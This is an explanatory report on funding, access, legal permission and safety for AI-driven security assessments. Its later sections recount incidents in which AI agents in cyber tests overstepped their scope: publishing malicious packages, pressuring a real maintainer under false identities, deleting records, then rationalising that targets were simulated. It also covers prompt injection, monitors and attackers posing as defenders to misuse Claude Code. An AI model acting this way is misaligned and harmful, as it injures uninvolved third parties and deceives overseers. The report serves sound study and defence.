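*Operation Patchlight* (2025), a plan by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes funding work both to find security flaws and to fix them. The plan, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would cost $2.4 billion over three years. The money could come from government, philanthropy and industry.

Of the proposed $2.4 billion, $1.4 billion would go to open-source software: $100 million in the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. Non-profit organisations would use this money to run long AI searches for flaws in the most important projects and to generate patches. They would also pay people to choose the projects, inspect the flaws and patches, and work with maintainers. The other $1 billion would fund AI tools for the staff who protect hospitals, power plants and other critical infrastructure. The main example is an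 assistant that helps system administrators install patches and fix any conflicts they cause.

Separately, AI companies would provide at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI use for five years, and give defenders early access to new models. The government could offer incentives in return, such as faster approval of data centre sites.

The argument for public money is that a criminal who exploits a flaw in open-source code can keep all the profit, while the benefit of fixing it is spread among millions of users. Each user therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to a figure Brundage cites, so the plan covers installing patches as well as writing them.

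If the $1.4 billion bought only tokens, it could pay for about 70,000 searches the size of Anthropic's OpenBSD search. Glasswing suggests that this would be a mistake, because maintainers are already struggling with the results of far fewer searches. The plan does pay for human labour, but it doesn't specify how the money would be split between labour and computing. Hiring enough experts as fast as the budget grows would also be difficult. The Alpha-Omega project, on which the plan models this work, had previously received only a few million dollars.

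### Funding since then

No public programme as large as Patchlight appears to have followed it. Gold Eagle, the US government's system for coordinating vulnerability reports, relies on the "existing authorities and resources" of federal agencies, so it provides no new funding for defenders' computing.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May 2026 with $5 billion, about twice Patchlight's direct budget. But it aims to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, so a volunteer project or a hospital without a Red Hat contract might benefit much less. Within about two months, the Linux Foundation, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security company Chainguard and a group from the financial industry had announced similar efforts to speed up repairs.

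Anthropic has mostly given help in kind, including the computing for Apache's scan and free searches for open-source projects that request them. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort through reports.

Some well-funded organisations also lack the staff to fix vulnerabilities. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". Help Net Security reported on a July survey by the company Echo of more than 80 senior US security leaders, in which 37% said that finding more flaws than they could fix was their biggest obstacle to making their software supply chain safer. Only 11% planned to make more scanning their next investment. According to Digital Watch, Britain's NCSC considers patching known flaws and controlling access more important for most organisations than searching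 for unknown flaws.

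## What access and permission does an AI assessor need?

An AI assessor needs a capable model that will do the work, a way into the systems, and the legal right to test them. Each comes from a different party, and having one doesn't provide the others. For example, a testing firm might have Anthropic's approval to use its strongest model and a login from a hospital for its booking site. If another company runs the site and never agreed to a test, the firm may still be breaking the law by testing it.

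### Access to a capable model

AI developers restrict hacking abilities because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. For example, a tester may ask for a program that triggers a flaw to prove the flaw is real, while a criminal would use the same program in an attack. The model usually can't distinguish between them, so developers block many such requests and make exceptions for people they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the widely available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Only organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

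Anthropic at first chose the users of Mythos Preview itself. In April 2026 it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 partners, including the three large companies named in Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and suppliers whose code many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

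Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos models themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which stood as follows in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Confirming and triaging flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
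| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None; the US government helps review applications |

Some assessments need no approval, because anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code. Defense Access covers confirming that a reported flaw is real, and attacking a live network requires Red Team Access. It may be hard to tell which tier a task needs, since the best way to confirm a flaw is often to write a small exploit for it.

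Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and, if they are organisations, confirm that they have basic protections such as multi-factor login. From 15 December they will need phishing-resistant login. Red Team applicants must also carry out background checks and use devices the organisation controls. An established testing firm can then qualify with one credential, such as CREST accreditation. A smaller firm without a credential must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

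Testing other organisations requires another approval. By default, members may use the programme only on their own systems, so a testing firm must also register each service it sells. Its staff can use Claude to test a client, but the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Scan for Good has a similar arrangement, in which specialists run the agent and report the results. The NSA's programme would probably be harder to run under these rules because contractors launch the tests themselves.

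#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI opened its scheme to a wider group earlier, announcing a pilot in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI was adding tiers that gave users access to stronger abilities as they proved more about themselves. The top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI now offers two kinds of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, presumably named after the security terms for defenders (blue teams) and testers who imitate attackers (red teams). Individuals, companies and governments apply separately, and OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security skills and planned defensive work.

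Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* rules, approved organisations could not extend their access to customers or other outside users. A testing firm should therefore check whether its approval covers work for clients.

Google's nearest equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which gives its partners a Gemini model specialised for security. Google also supports Scan for Good, which gives organisations the results of AI testing without giving them a model.

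#### When safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic warns that the model may refuse approved users even when their tier allows the work. In the university study, two agents refused an authorised test and found nothing.

Safeguards can also change which model answers a request. Claude Fable 5, released in June, passed some security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions. The share is probably much higher in security assessments, because most people use the model for things other than security.

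A model's safeguards tend to block exploits, which are the best evidence that a finding is real. An assessor without special access may therefore list many suspected flaws that it cannot confirm. The assessment report should record which tests the model refused and which a weaker model carried out.

#### Does restricted access favour large organisations?

The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release. Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense because a fix to an operating system protects every hospital that installs it.

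The drawback is that a few AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios points out that advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. A rural hospital could hardly meet a standard based on harm to 100 million people. When Glasswing had about 200 partners, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

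Updates from large software makers also don't fix a hospital's own mistakes. For example, no update will remove an administrator's key that somebody left on a public server. Scan for Good found several problems of this kind, and the organisations that have them often can't afford a security team.

The October rules partly address this complaint. An individual can apply for Defense Access, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of Mythos Preview's original price. But a small organisation still needs someone who can run the tests. Without one, it will probably benefit more from a testing firm or a free service than from direct access to the model.

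Anthropic has also started to offer Mythos's results to customers without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can give the model instructions, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or an alert. Business customers can use Claude Security to have Mythos scan code they own, list the flaws and suggest repairs. They can't tell it to write an exploit, so they may need another tool to prove that a finding is real.

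Even approved users can lose access suddenly. In June, the US government cited security concerns and forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government relaxed the order weeks later, and Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. An assessor with a deadline therefore needs a backup model, such as one that anyone can download.

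### Access to the organisation's systems

The organisation decides what the assessor can see and do. It can provide any of these four kinds of access, and a thorough assessment usually combines several:

| Access | What it allows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Following any path through the program, and running a private copy | Live settings, and other defences around the program |
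| Test accounts | Checking what each kind of user can see and change | Features that none of the accounts can reach |
| Staging copy | Running exploits that might crash the system or damage data | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| Production system | Confirming what an attacker could really reach today | Flaws that are too dangerous to test on a live service |

Test accounts are easy to set up and particularly useful for finding access-control flaws. A hospital testing its booking site, for example, could create accounts for a receptionist and two invented patients with invented appointments. The agent logs in as one patient and requests the other's appointment. If the site returns it, the agent has proved the flaw without seeing any real patient's data. With only one account, the agent could request a record but might not know whether the patient was entitled to see it.

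A staging copy is useful only if it resembles the live system. AISI's copy did, and its agents could attempt attacks there that would be too risky on a system with real users. Many smaller organisations have no staging copy, or have one that is months out of date. Staging copies can also contain real customer records or working production passwords, so the owner should check for these before giving an agent access.

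An AI agent can inspect a production system without permission to change it. The organisation can give it a cloud account that only reads settings, which is enough to find a public storage folder or an employee with excessive permissions. The agent can then test a suspected attack on a copy of the system, and an engineer can make one careful check of the live system. Each account should have its own name and an expiry date, so the organisation can recognise the agent's actions in its logs and remove its access afterwards.

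### Sending private code to an AI company

Most of the best models run on their developers' computers or in a cloud service, so an assessor usually has to send them the material under test. By the end of an assessment, the data sent can include the organisation's source code, passwords the agent found and a working method of getting into the payroll database. Anyone who stole this data could attack the organisation without first having to search for weaknesses.

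AI companies keep some of this material to detect misuse. Anthropic stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and its verification programme normally requires that people can review whatever its automated safety checks flag. A penetration test looks like an attack, so the most sensitive parts of an assessment are probably the most likely to be flagged. Forrester also warns clients that governments may be able to see the stored data.

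Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can use the verification programme for their own systems without Anthropic storing the data. Anthropic is preparing another option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's infrastructure. It was not yet generally available in early December.

Removing passwords and personal data from a repository before sending it to the model reduces the harm from a leak, but scanning for exposed passwords then requires a separate tool. A downloadable model can run entirely on the organisation's own machines, if it is good enough for the task.

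The British hackathons avoided much of this problem by starting with public code, which the AI companies could already read. The findings still needed protection until the departments fixed the flaws. The second phase includes closed code, so departments will also have to decide which companies may see it, where those companies may store it and for how long.

### Legal permission to test

Approval from an AI company doesn't authorise anyone to test a computer, so Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

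The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. They don't exceed it by only breaking a rule about how to use information they are allowed to see. An agent that starts with an ordinary employee's login can therefore read that employee's files, but the system owner's agreement has to cover its attempts to read everyone else's.

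The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy didn't change the law, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform any function while intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. Directing an agent to guess passwords could therefore be an offence even if every guess is wrong. Consent must come from someone entitled to control access to the program or data. Parliament passed the Act without a specific defence for well-meaning research, and ministers said in late 2025 that they intended to add one.

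Both laws depend on what a person intended, which makes an agent's mistakes hard to judge. If an agent unexpectedly leaves its scope, its operator may not have committed a crime. That would be harder to argue if the operator had seen the agent do this before and ran it again without a firewall rule to stop it. The operator could also be sued for any damage, whatever they intended.

A written agreement should list the exact systems, dates, accounts and permitted actions, and name a person who can stop the test. An instruction like "Test our website" is too vague, because the agent might follow links to dozens of other systems.

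#### Disclosure policies and safe harbour

Some organisations give the public permission in advance through a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders which systems they may test, which methods they may use and how to report what they find. Many such policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published a joint guide to these policies, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. Its advice includes how to set the scope of testing, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

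Safe harbour is conditional. The bug bounty platform Intigriti tells researchers that any system not listed as a permitted target is automatically out of scope. An agent could easily break such a rule. For example, an older version of Wiz's *Security Disclosures* allowed tests of app.wiz.io and docs.wiz.io but prohibited tests of auth.wiz.io and support.wiz.io. An agent that maps the company by collecting every address ending in "wiz.io" would find all four. Its scaffold has to block the two prohibited addresses, because the model might treat a login server as the most promising target.

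The same policy required testers to stop immediately if they noticed a system slowing down. A person working by hand can do this easily, but an operator with fifty agents needs software that detects slowdowns and stops every agent. Some policies ban automated scanning, so an operator should read the policy before sending an agent.

#### Cloud hosts and other third parties

An organisation can only give permission for what it controls. A hospital may own the data in its booking system, rent the server from a cloud provider and buy the software from another company. Large cloud providers generally let customers test the machines they rent, under published rules that prohibit methods such as flooding a service with traffic. If the software company runs the booking system for its customers, the hospital normally needs that company's consent to test the system.

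People can confuse making software with running it. In the WordPress support forum post *CISA 3rd Party Auth to Conduct Scans/Tests*, jessicabwd asked who at WordPress should sign an authorisation form before CISA tested a company website. A volunteer moderator replied that WordPress.org didn't need to be involved because the test did not touch its systems. The company that hosted the website was more likely to need to sign.

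Attack chains make it harder to stay within the systems that the assessor has permission to test. An agent might find a password on the hospital's server that also opens the supplier's network. The agent can report the password, but using it would be an attack on a company that never agreed to the test.

#### What does "where authorized" mean in Scan for Good?

Luttwak and Nagli write that Wiz will use its agent on public websites, applications and interfaces "where authorized". When an operator applies to the programme, Wiz can ask for explicit permission and agree on a scope. The phrase could also cover organisations that never applied but have a disclosure policy that invites outside testing. Large technology companies often have such a policy, but a municipality or a small charity may not.

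Permission matters most when a researcher moves from seeing a possible flaw to confirming it. The national archive's server exposed an administrator's key on a public web page. Anyone could open the page, but using the key to open the archive would require permission. The rail operator's leaked sessions raise the same problem, because the surest way to confirm that a session works is to use it.

Wiz goes only far enough to confirm the impact, which limits the harm but does not replace the owner's consent. CISA's support for the programme does not replace it either, because CISA does not control a hospital's or a railway's systems. Wiz says it privately discloses the problems to the affected organisations and helps to fix them, but this does not prove that the owner agreed to the test beforehand. An organisation that joins should get the scope in writing, including what Wiz may do with a password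 or key that its agent finds.

### What does Executive Order 14409 direct?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals with all three kinds of permission, though mostly through voluntary arrangements.

It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make security tools and services easier to obtain. The intended users include states, local authorities and organisations that run critical infrastructure, among them small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. The tools may include "covered frontier models" where appropriate. These are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the NSA sets using classified tests. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted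 partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order does not guarantee a model to any particular hospital and creates no right that a hospital could enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the government would pay for expanded services to states and local authorities.

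The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. This gives well-meaning testers another reason to get permission in writing, although it doesn't change what counts as authorisation.

#### What has happened since June

Much of the progress on access has come through companies. In August, Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to extend Glasswing to more protectors of critical infrastructure, provided they met strict security requirements. A rural hospital with one IT employee might not meet them, although it may need the help more than a large utility. Scan for Good followed in September, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, linked it to the order. It may suit a small hospital better than access to a model would, because Wiz does the testing. Since October, infrastructure operators have also been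 able to apply for Defense Access.

California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the program's aims include detecting vulnerabilities and strengthening networks.

The order's clearinghouse is further along, as the government announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The order required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA and others, so that organisations could coordinate their scans, confirm the flaws they found and decide which to fix first. Without such coordination, ten banks might each pay to scan the same open-source library and send its maintainers ten reports of the same flaw.

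*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a Gold Eagle tool, launched in August, that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used to notify software makers. Gold Eagle doesn't order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

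*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations prioritise repairs. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, CISA's former chief information officer, Bob Costello, said the project could be particularly valuable to small operators such as local governments, which may lack the resources to find new flaws themselves.

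Information about unfixed flaws is also valuable to attackers, and the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering it in federal systems could attract them. When Gold Eagle launched in July, its administrators were still building a way to share flaws without leaking them, and the government had not said how it would protect sensitive data.

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that giving flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, told GovCIO that companies had seen little detail about their legal protections and might be especially reluctant to report flaws that had no fix. A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle depended on a 2015 information-sharing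 law, which was due to expire in September unless Congress renewed it. A bank considering a report should therefore ask its lawyers which protections currently apply, and whether they cover flaws in its own systems as well as in a supplier's product.

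## Can an AI assessor harm the systems it tests?

An authorised test can crash a server, destroy data or affect a company that never agreed to be tested. Human penetration testers have always run most of these risks. An AI agent makes some of them worse because it works quickly, often in many copies at once and sometimes with nobody watching. The one new risk is that text in the target's systems can mislead the agent.

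### How a test does damage

The simplest kind of damage is overload. Every request uses some of a server's capacity, and an old booking system may crash under a scan that a modern one would handle easily. Human testers cause this too, usually by running a scanner too fast. With an agent, the problem may be harder to see, because fifty sub-agents can each send a modest number of requests and together overwhelm the server.

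Tests can also change or delete data. To prove that a form is unsafe, a tester may have to place a false order or upload a file, and may forget to remove it afterwards. An experienced person is wary of anything on a live system that looks like a delete command, but an agent may run it to find out what it does.

Proving an access-control flaw often means opening a record that the tester should not be able to see. A careful person stops after one record, but an agent may download the whole table. The records may then also be stored in the agent's logs and on the AI company's servers.

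Any tester can test a system outside the agreed scope by mistyping an address. An AI agent has more chances to go out of scope, because it picks its own next target from what it has just found.

Hidden instructions affect only AI assessors. A web page or a comment in source code can contain text telling an AI agent to ignore a folder, for example. A human tester would find this odd and probably report it. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the target's text as the same kind of input, so it may follow either. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. A previous intruder or a dishonest employee might plant such text, though the system's owner has little reason to. The agent could then wrongly report that a system is secure, or take a harmful action using the passwords and network access it already has.

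### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The clearest example of an agent leaving its scope comes from AISI's testing. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models tried to find protected data on two simulated networks, across 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave the rest of the internet alone.

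In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

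The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation while it ran.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not succeed without going outside the scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

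One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts. This is evidence that agents act on instructions they come across. But these instructions offered help with the task, so an agent might be less willing to follow text that worked against the task.

### What the replays found

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other and published separate accounts on 23 October. AISI's account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes a replay of the attack, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. The replay had no internet access, and a second model invented the responses to each action.

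The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that Mythos 5 used to remember its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers paused it at the same point and asked about the attack, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A further section telling it not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

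Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. One common reason was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every faulty argument they identified supported carrying on. They suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

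They then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. Three of those four are Anthropic's newer models, and their low rates may reflect rapid progress at the company. However, these three were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they might act differently in a real assessment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

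Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). It notes that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general models were off and that AISI no longer allows internet access as standard. Anthropic did not use these conditions to excuse the model, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summarises the company's verdict as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

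### Similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents from its own cyber tests. In each, the instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems in scope.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
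- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers found that clearer evidence of a real target barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

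In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Zafar (2026) recounts in *Six Months Later* that the models were looking for solutions to the test and reached Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models, an internal research prototype (OpenAI, 2026).

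A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also entered other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

### What do the incidents mean for commercial assessments?

The 21% and 60% figures don't measure the chance that a commercial agent will attack a third party, because all of these tests ran without the usual safeguards and many gave the agent a puzzle that was very hard or had no permitted solution. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the safeguards in its products. There appear to be no published figures for how often commercial AI assessments cause damage.

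The risk also depends on the product. An agent that reads source code in a sandbox with no internet connection can hardly disrupt a live service. NodeZero uses pre-written attacks, so it has less freedom to improvise than a general agent with a command line.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look, however. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a penetration tester using Claude gives it that instruction. Vetted testers can also use Mythos 5, which lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

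A well-defended organisation may also resemble one of the unsolvable puzzles, because the agent may find no way in within the scope. The most promising route left may then run through a supplier. The security company Sophos warns that an agent pointed at a customer's own systems could attack the customer's suppliers without permission. Sophos has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells protection against attacks, but the incidents support this one. An assessor can reduce the risk by making "no flaw found" an acceptable result, and the Opus 4.6 case suggests this is worth doing.

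Zafar, whose company Hadrian sells AI penetration tests, argues that the incidents are evidence of what models can do, not of malicious goals. That is fair, as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found goals beyond the task. But if an agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier suffers the same loss whatever the agent's goal was.

### Precautions and what they cost

Most of the precautions are ordinary ones from human penetration testing:

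| Precaution | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | Crashes, lost data, exposed records | Building the copy and keeping it up to date |
| Network limits | Actions outside the scope | Listing every permitted system, and leaving some real attack routes untested |
| Approval before risky actions | Deleted data, misuse of captured passwords | Staff time, and delays while the agent waits |
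| Live observation | Harm that nobody predicted | A person's attention for the whole run |
| Stop control | Further harm once somebody notices a problem | Keeping somebody on call |
| Logs | Nothing during the test, but they show what to repair | Storing and protecting sensitive records |

Network limits matter most for keeping an agent within its scope, because they work whatever the model does. A written rule is still worth including, since Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, but Mythos 5 sometimes violated even a direct prohibition. AISI could remove internet access from most of its tests, but a company testing a public website can't, so it needs a firewall that blocks every address not on a permitted list. The firewall will also block the software libraries and code-hosting sites that the agent would normally use, so someone has to supply the necessary tools in advance.

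If a person must approve the agent's risky actions, the organisation has to decide which actions count as risky. In one of the three methods AISI used to test its own cloud platform, a researcher approved every action. This is safe but loses much of the time saved by automation. A hospital might instead let the agent read pages freely and require approval before it changes data, uses a captured password or sends anything to a new address. Too many requests would encourage the reviewer to approve them without reading them.

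Automatic monitors can help, but they should check the agent's actions as well as its explanations. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

A stop control should cut off the agent's network access and accounts, not just message it to stop. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Mythos 5's malicious package stayed public for about an hour, according to Zafar, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

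Logs are the only way to learn about some incidents. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Reviewing logs can be a large job, though. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

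### Can people supervise thousands of assessments?

The observers in the university test of ARTEMIS were a researcher who could stop the agent and IT staff who knew about the test. This arrangement suited one network and a few runs.

Suppose a government wanted the same for 10,000 organisations, with one observer for each 16-hour run. At £50 an hour and 1,700 hours a year, as in the earlier cost example:

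- one organisation: 16 hours × £50 = £800
- 10,000 organisations: 160,000 hours = about 94 person-years, or £8 million

A second observer would double this to about 188 person-years, which is still less than the 265 person-years needed to review the findings at the hackathons' rate. Observing longer tests would take more time than that. The NSA's programme averaged about 100 hours per contractor, and one observer for tests of that length at 10,000 organisations would take almost 590 person-years. Watching one agent around the clock all year would take about five people, so 10,000 organisations would need more than 50,000 people.

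The calculation also assumes that one person can follow what the agent is doing. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and Cloudflare runs about fifty, which produce far more output than anyone can read in real time. A large programme would therefore have to use software to monitor the runs and alert a person when something looks wrong. If one person covered 20 runs at a time, the 94 person-years would fall to about five.

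The supervisor also has to make the right decision, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June. A supervisor covering 20 runs on unfamiliar networks would probably find it harder to tell a normal attack on the customer from an attack on somebody else. Supervision on this scale therefore makes sense only where a firewall already confines each agent to its customer's systems. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the same standard for AISI's own tests, in which the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

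Small organisations would need the most help limiting harm from a test. A charity with no IT staff can't write firewall rules or respond to alerts overnight, so whoever runs the programme would have to do both, and would need the charity's permission in advance to shut the test down.

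## Do large-scale AI assessments help attackers too?

An AI agent takes much the same steps to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited whether the person directing the agent plans to report the flaw or use it. This is why people call AI security testing "dual-use".

*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) gives a small example of how AI could help attackers. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin installed on more than 40,000 websites. Finding, testing and reporting it took him six hours. A criminal could have found the flaw the same way and kept it secret.

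Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how a US national laboratory used Claude to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant in three hours instead of several weeks. This lets defenders test each improvement quickly, but an attacker could save the same amount of time.

Some people act as both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the criminal had broken into and extorted.

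A programme that assesses thousands of organisations has to consider three risks:

- Attackers may run similar agents against the same organisations.
- Somebody may steal the programme's list of flaws that nobody has repaired yet.
- Attackers may use testing tools that the programme or its researchers publish.

Attackers will run their own agents whether or not the programme exists, but its organisers decide how to store findings and whether to publish tools.

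### Attacks on many organisations at once

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered the group using the coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

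A much less skilled attacker reached more victims a few months later. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in FortiGate's software. AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown.

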